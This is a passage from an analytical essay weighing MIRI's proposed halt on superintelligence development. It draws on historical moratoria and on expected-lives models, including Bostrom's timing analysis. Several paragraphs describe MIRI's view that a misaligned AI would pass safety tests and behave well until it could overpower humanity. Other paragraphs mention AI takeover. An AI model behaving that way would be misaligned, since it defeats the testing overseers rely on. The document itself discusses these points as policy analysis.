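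MIRI responds to the fear of state power in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the book's supplement. It argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. In its view, stopping one research programme would be a big change for the AI industry but a very small one for societies that already accept state involvement in much of life. The ban would also apply to governments. And because frontier AI now needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, MIRI argues, a ban need not intrude on ordinary people.

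The nuclear comparison is fair for the ban itself, but less so for enforcing it over several decades. Nuclear inspectors look for uranium and large factories, while the halt would also require governments to track researchers and restrict what they could publish. MIRI says meaningful AI development might become possible on a laptop in ten years if progress continues. A halt that slowed progress without stopping it would only postpone that point, and enforcement could become more intrusive over time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse such powers. They recommend multilateral control, narrow authority and transparency as safeguards, but a council of two offers little multilateral control.

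MIRI's answer to *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* is "No." It thinks researchers would probably find much more efficient methods eventually, or somebody would get around the ban. MIRI also thinks a permanent halt would be wrong. It guesses that keeping humanity at its present level forever would take draconian control over people's thoughts and activities, and it wants humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars and become what they wish. This is good evidence of what MIRI intends, but MIRI would not be on the council, which might include governments that had grown comfortable with the controls or feared losing their position if development resumed.

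### How four earlier restraints ended or lasted

The shortest of four well-known precedents for a halt lasted seven months. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that new combinations might spread disease. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume. Riskier experiments would need stricter precautions, some would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and the riskiest would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them as the research continued without disaster.

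That moratorium ended quickly because scientists found a middle course between a ban and complete freedom. The same approach could partly work for AI. Finke, for example, imagines a series of small increases in the training cap, each with its own condition. But the Asilomar scientists could start with safe experiments and learn from them, whereas MIRI argues that the most dangerous step with AI, the first critical try, can't be practiced safely beforehand. Many of the people who decided at Asilomar also wanted to get back to work. Their decision turned out well, but it is weak support for leaving such choices to people who want the work to resume.

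In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories had alarmed the public that summer, the US government paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. Officials commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits, and an advisory board debated it. Scientists still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the risk when the government lifted the pause in December 2017. It did so because it had a new procedure, under which a panel would review the most dangerous proposals before funding them. Critics later complained that the panel worked in secret and reviewed very few projects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on dangerous research of this kind until officials wrote a stronger policy.

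The gain-of-function case shows how a halt on AI might end without anyone solving alignment. Officials under pressure could create a review board, present it as a substitute for a solution and allow work to resume. In the case of viruses, the government was able to pause the work again more than seven years later. The draft agreement does not prohibit such an ending if the United States and China both accept it.

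Commercial whaling shows the opposite danger, that a halt meant to be reviewed can become very hard to end. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to assess whale stocks by 1990 and consider new limits. In 1994 the commission accepted its scientists' cautious method for calculating safe catches, but it never used the method because members could not agree on inspections. By then many governments opposed killing whales at all, so evidence that some populations could withstand hunting was no longer enough to lift the ban. Changing the catch limits also takes three-quarters of the votes, so a 2006 resolution calling the moratorium unnecessary, which passed by 33 votes to 32, could not end it. The moratorium is still in force, though Norway hunts under a formal objection and Japan left the commission in 2019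 to resume commercial whaling.

A halt on superintelligence could outlive its reasons in the same way. Voters might come to oppose superintelligence because of lost jobs or on religious grounds, and then no proof of alignment would persuade their governments. Because the statement requires public buy-in, that opposition would be a legitimate reason to continue the halt. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met such conditions. The voting rule also matters, since a one-vote majority could not lift the whaling ban but one on the fifteen-member council could raise the training limit under the September treaty. A country that lost patience could do what Japan did, but MIRI's drafts would then allow others to destroy its data centres.

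The Non-Proliferation Treaty lasted because its members chose to keep it. It took effect in 1970 and required a conference after twenty-five years, where a majority would decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a formal vote. Most countries valued the assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons, and the United States and its allies had campaigned hard for a permanent treaty. The five recognised nuclear powers also accepted new commitments, including a goal of concluding a nuclear test ban by 1996, and agreed to stronger reviews of the treaty.

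The other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lost their main source of leverage when it became permanent in 1995. The nuclear powers had promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline, but they still have their weapons, and nobody can threaten to let the treaty expire if they fail to negotiate. Like that treaty today, the draft agreement would have unlimited duration and a privileged group of members, but it would have both from the start. It also sets no deadline for the research that might end the halt. The September treaty invited voluntary contributions to alignment research, but the corresponding article of the November text does not.

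Finke recommends a fixed period instead. A new organisation, founded at the start, would use that time to work out the conditions under which AI development could safely continue, and countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Neither of MIRI's drafts assigns that job to anyone. But the whaling commission also had a deadline, and its members could let it pass because the ban continued without a new decision. If the halt instead expired unless members renewed it, a single power could end it by refusing to agree. A safer arrangement would keep the halt in force by default, but require the organisation to publish its conditions by a set date and give a reasoned ruling on every claim that they had been met. Governments could still reject its findings, but they would have to do so openly.

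## Is a delay of decades worth its cost?

A halt that ended on time, with a sound solution to alignment, would still have caused losses every year. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI abilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up America's technological lead. If the halt lowered world economic growth from 3% a year to 2%, average income after thirty years would be about a quarter lower than otherwise. The largest loss may be medical, because about 62 million people die every year, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

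According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's other leaders agree that AGI could help prevent catastrophes caused by biology or nanotechnology. MIRI also accepts that delay can kill. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the US Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by holding up good drugs than it saves by blocking dangerous ones. By the same reasoning, MIRI has to count the people who would die during a long halt, so its case depends on the risk from superintelligence being large enough to outweigh those deaths.

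### Counting lives on both sides

Suppose that a safe superintelligence would end all deaths at once, and that a halt would remove all the risk of building one. Waiting *T* years then costs 62 million × *T* lives. Building it now, with a chance *p* of killing all 8.2 billion people, costs *p* × 8.2 billion lives on average. The two are equal when

*T* = *p* × 8.2 billion / 62 million ≈ 132 × *p* years.

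A thirty-year halt would lose about 1.9 billion lives, the same as the expected deaths from a 23% chance of killing everyone. If the risk from building now is 10%, a halt longer than about 13 years loses more lives than it saves on average, so thirty years is too long. If the risk is 90%, as MIRI estimates, building now would kill 7.4 billion people on average, about four times as many as would be lost in the halt.

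The answer changes if either assumption fails:

| Risk if built now | Break-even delay if the halt removes all the risk | If it removes half the risk | If it removes all the risk and other medicine prevents half the deaths meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 years | 3 years | 13 years |
| 10% | 13 years | 7 years | 26 years |
| 25% | 33 years | 17 years | 66 years |
| 50% | 66 years | 33 years | Over a century |
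| 90% | Over a century | 60 years | Over a century |

The last column also applies if superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths, or if only half of humanity would get its treatments.

The third column matters most for MIRI, because a high risk justifies a long halt only if the halt reduces it. If thirty years of research lowered the risk from 90% to 80%, the break-even delay would be only 13 years. To save as many lives as it loses, a thirty-year halt has to lower the risk by at least 23 percentage points. The ten-year delay to 2040 that the AI Futures Project proposes would have to lower it by about 8 points.

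The calculation also counts everyone who dies during the halt, including people not yet born. After a century, almost everyone alive today would be dead, so someone who cared only about them would never accept a delay that long, even at a 90% risk.

Scher and colleagues reject even a 10% risk by comparison with the nuclear industry. The comparison is fair about how seriously societies take risks imposed on the public, but it leaves out the harm of waiting. A regulator can demand near-perfect safety from a reactor partly because people can get electricity in other ways, whereas nobody has another cure for ageing. On the assumptions above, refusing a 10% risk for thirty years would lead to more than twice as many expected deaths as taking it.

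Their better argument is that governments do not have to commit to thirty years at the start. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and leaders can still end an agreement early if it is designed to last longer. A five-year delay would mean the loss of about 310 million lives, equal to the expected deaths from a 4% chance of extinction. Governments could then decide whether to continue for another five years, depending on how much the research had achieved.

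### Bostrom's case for a shorter delay

In February 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned about superintelligence for many years, published a detailed case against long delays, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by noting that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart disease, where the patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

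Bostrom asks which choice gives people alive today the most years of life. He takes their average remaining life expectancy to be 40 years. With superintelligence, he assumes, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If the only choices are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

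that is, whenever the risk is below 97%. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

He then lets people wait while research reduces the risk. If they launch after *T* years, their life expectancy is

40 × (1 − *e*^(−*T*/40)) + 1,400 × *e*^(−*T*/40) × (1 − *p*(*T*)).

People's expected remaining lifespan is the sum of two terms. The first is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years of life that would follow. If the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, to 18% and then 16.2%, the best wait is eight months. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 9.4 years.

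Slow research does not always justify a longer wait, because people die while it makes little difference. For a starting risk of 90%, no steady rate of progress gives a best wait of more than about 26 years, and even then people would launch with the risk still above 60%. (One entry in Bostrom's table is too low. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, but a reader recalculated it as 31.4, which agrees with the formula.)

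Bostrom's assumption about deaths makes waiting look costlier than it is. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, he has 2.5% of people die every year from the start. The actual figure is about 0.76%, because most people are young and will die decades from now. With the risk falling by a tenth each year, the same formula gives these results:

| Starting risk | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.76% die each year |
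|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 5 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 90% | 15 years | 26 years |

The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the right answer lies between the two columns, and for short delays it is close to the second. This correction supports delays of a decade or two, but not the several decades that MIRI has in mind.

The results also depend heavily on what people are assumed to value. In the basic model, people facing a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year should launch at once. If they value each future year 3% less than the one before, they should wait 29 years, because the distant centuries they might gain count for little. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should again launch at once. If, in addition, each extra year matters less to people the more years they already have, they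 should wait 4.4 years.

### When a pause would help most

Bostrom thinks researchers would learn fastest once AGI existed, because they could study the real system and use it to help with the work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, and with 80% or more it is 6.3 years. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and pausing just before deploying it widely.

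MIRI wants a halt before anyone trains a dangerous system, while Bostrom's plan would halt development after one exists. Researchers would then be working with the system MIRI fears most, at the time when competitors were most eager to use it.

Bostrom and MIRI also disagree about what safety tests could reveal. In Bostrom's model, a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time, so a few tests will usually expose it. MIRI expects a system with the wrong goals to behave well until it could overpower humanity. If such a system passed every test, Bostrom's plan would lead people to launch it sooner, even though the results were no evidence that it was safe.

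Bostrom does not claim that his results justify a particular policy, and he lists ways that a pause could go wrong. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, where outsiders would see less of it. He adds that a delay could be renewed indefinitely if the people in charge were never old or sick, since each new group would have its own reasons to wait.

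### If future generations count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counted only people alive today. He left the effect on later generations for another paper, which he said he might never write. In the online discussion of the first paper, he wrote that he would not endorse counting only people alive today, all things considered, but that this view might deserve some weight in a more complicated one.

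Even a little concern for later generations makes the wait much longer. One reader reran the model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to improve humanity's chances. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year, they would still expect to live about 1,000 years, but the wait would grow from eight months to 11 years. If they would give up half, the wait would be at least 28 years in every scenario the reader tried.

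Someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival would ignore the deaths during the halt and consider only whether delay makes extinction less likely. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delay gives alignment researchers more time but also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other threats, such as engineered pandemics, that a superintelligence might prevent. Delay therefore helps if it lowers the risk from AI by more than it adds from other threats. Suppose those threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. A thirty-year halt would then add about 3 percentage points of risk, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI from 10% to 5%. If only the lives of people alive today counted, the same improvement would justify a delay of less than seven years.

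This reasoning does not lead to a permanent halt or a demand for zero risk. Binder (2021) modeled the same trade-off earlier in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. Once research slows enough, the yearly risk from everything else exceeds the AI risk that another year of research can remove.

Some people reject the appeal to future generations altogether. Bostrom's older argument was that the future could hold more than 10²³ human lives, so even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction would outweigh billions of deaths. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this argument was about disasters that end all intelligent life, such as an asteroid strike, whereas an AI takeover would leave intelligent machines that might build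 a civilisation worth having. Yudkowsky and Soares think that is very unlikely, and illustrate the point with the example of a chatbot called Mink.

### What narrow AI could supply during a halt

MIRI hopes to keep much of the benefit of AI without the danger by leaving existing models in use and exempting medical AI that does not become dangerously general. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a society worried about slowing down could speed up something else, for instance by building more nuclear power plants and letting biochemists run more experiments on making people healthier.

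Medical advances from narrow AI and ordinary research would reduce the number of deaths during a halt. If they gradually came to prevent more deaths, reaching half of them by the thirtieth year, they would prevent about a quarter of the deaths during a thirty-year halt. The total would fall from 1.9 billion to 1.4 billion, and the risk of extinction that would kill as many people in expectation would fall from 23% to 17%.

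Bostrom agrees about the direction of this effect. He calculates that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. In his scenario with a starting risk of 80%, the best pause lengthens from 6.3 years to 18 if death rates fall to the level he expects from superintelligence, and to about 34 if people also discount the future half as much. One reader complained that Bostrom treats such progress as a side case and never estimates how likely it is.

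He has some reason for caution. New treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people, so AI short of superintelligence would probably not change death rates quickly. MIRI's fears about medical AI limit the benefit further, since the exemption would probably cover tools for particular tasks, such as finding drug candidates, but not an AI that could act as a general medical researcher. Those tools could still help a great deal, but nobody has shown that they could replace half of what a safe superintelligence might do.

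### Disagreements about facts and about values

Most of the distance between MIRI and Bostrom is about facts. They give different answers to these questions, which evidence could in principle settle:

- How likely is a superintelligence built soon to kill everyone?
- How much would each year of research lower that risk, and would it fall steadily or only after a breakthrough?
- Could researchers safely learn from a finished AGI?
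- How many deaths could medicine prevent without one?

When the risk is very high and research can remove it, the choice to wait depends little on one's values. By Bostrom's measure, and with the high death rate he assumes, launching superintelligence at a 90% risk gives people an average of 140 more years of life, while waiting thirty years for a method with no risk gives them about 680. If MIRI is right about the danger and about what research could achieve, even someone who cared only about people alive today should therefore choose the halt.

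At a 10% risk, launching now would give people alive today an average life expectancy of 1,260 years, and waiting thirty years would cut that almost in half. Someone who also cared about later generations could still reasonably prefer to wait. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and disagree about the halt because one of them gives more weight to people who do not exist yet.

They might also disagree about whether averages are the right comparison. A reader of Bostrom's paper imagined an offer to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, yet it gives the average person alive today the same odds as a 97% chance that everyone dies. The reader argued that risking everyone's death is worse, since the random killing would at least leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that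 he had shown only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance.

Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from launching superintelligence, and Bostrom concludes that they should generally want it earlier than young and comfortable people. But not everyone's opinion follows their self-interest. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58 and so has more to fear from a long wait than most people, yet in *Full speed ahead* he calls the argument for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances.

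How much most people care about the distant future is partly a factual question. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one side pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people did not, when asked directly, regard extinction as uniquely bad. The other side pointed to climate policies that look many decades ahead, and argued that people ignore the far future mainly because they cannot predict it. Better surveys could show how many people would accept a given risk in exchange for a longer life, but not whether those people would be justified in imposing that risk on everyone else, or whether the others would be justified in making them wait.
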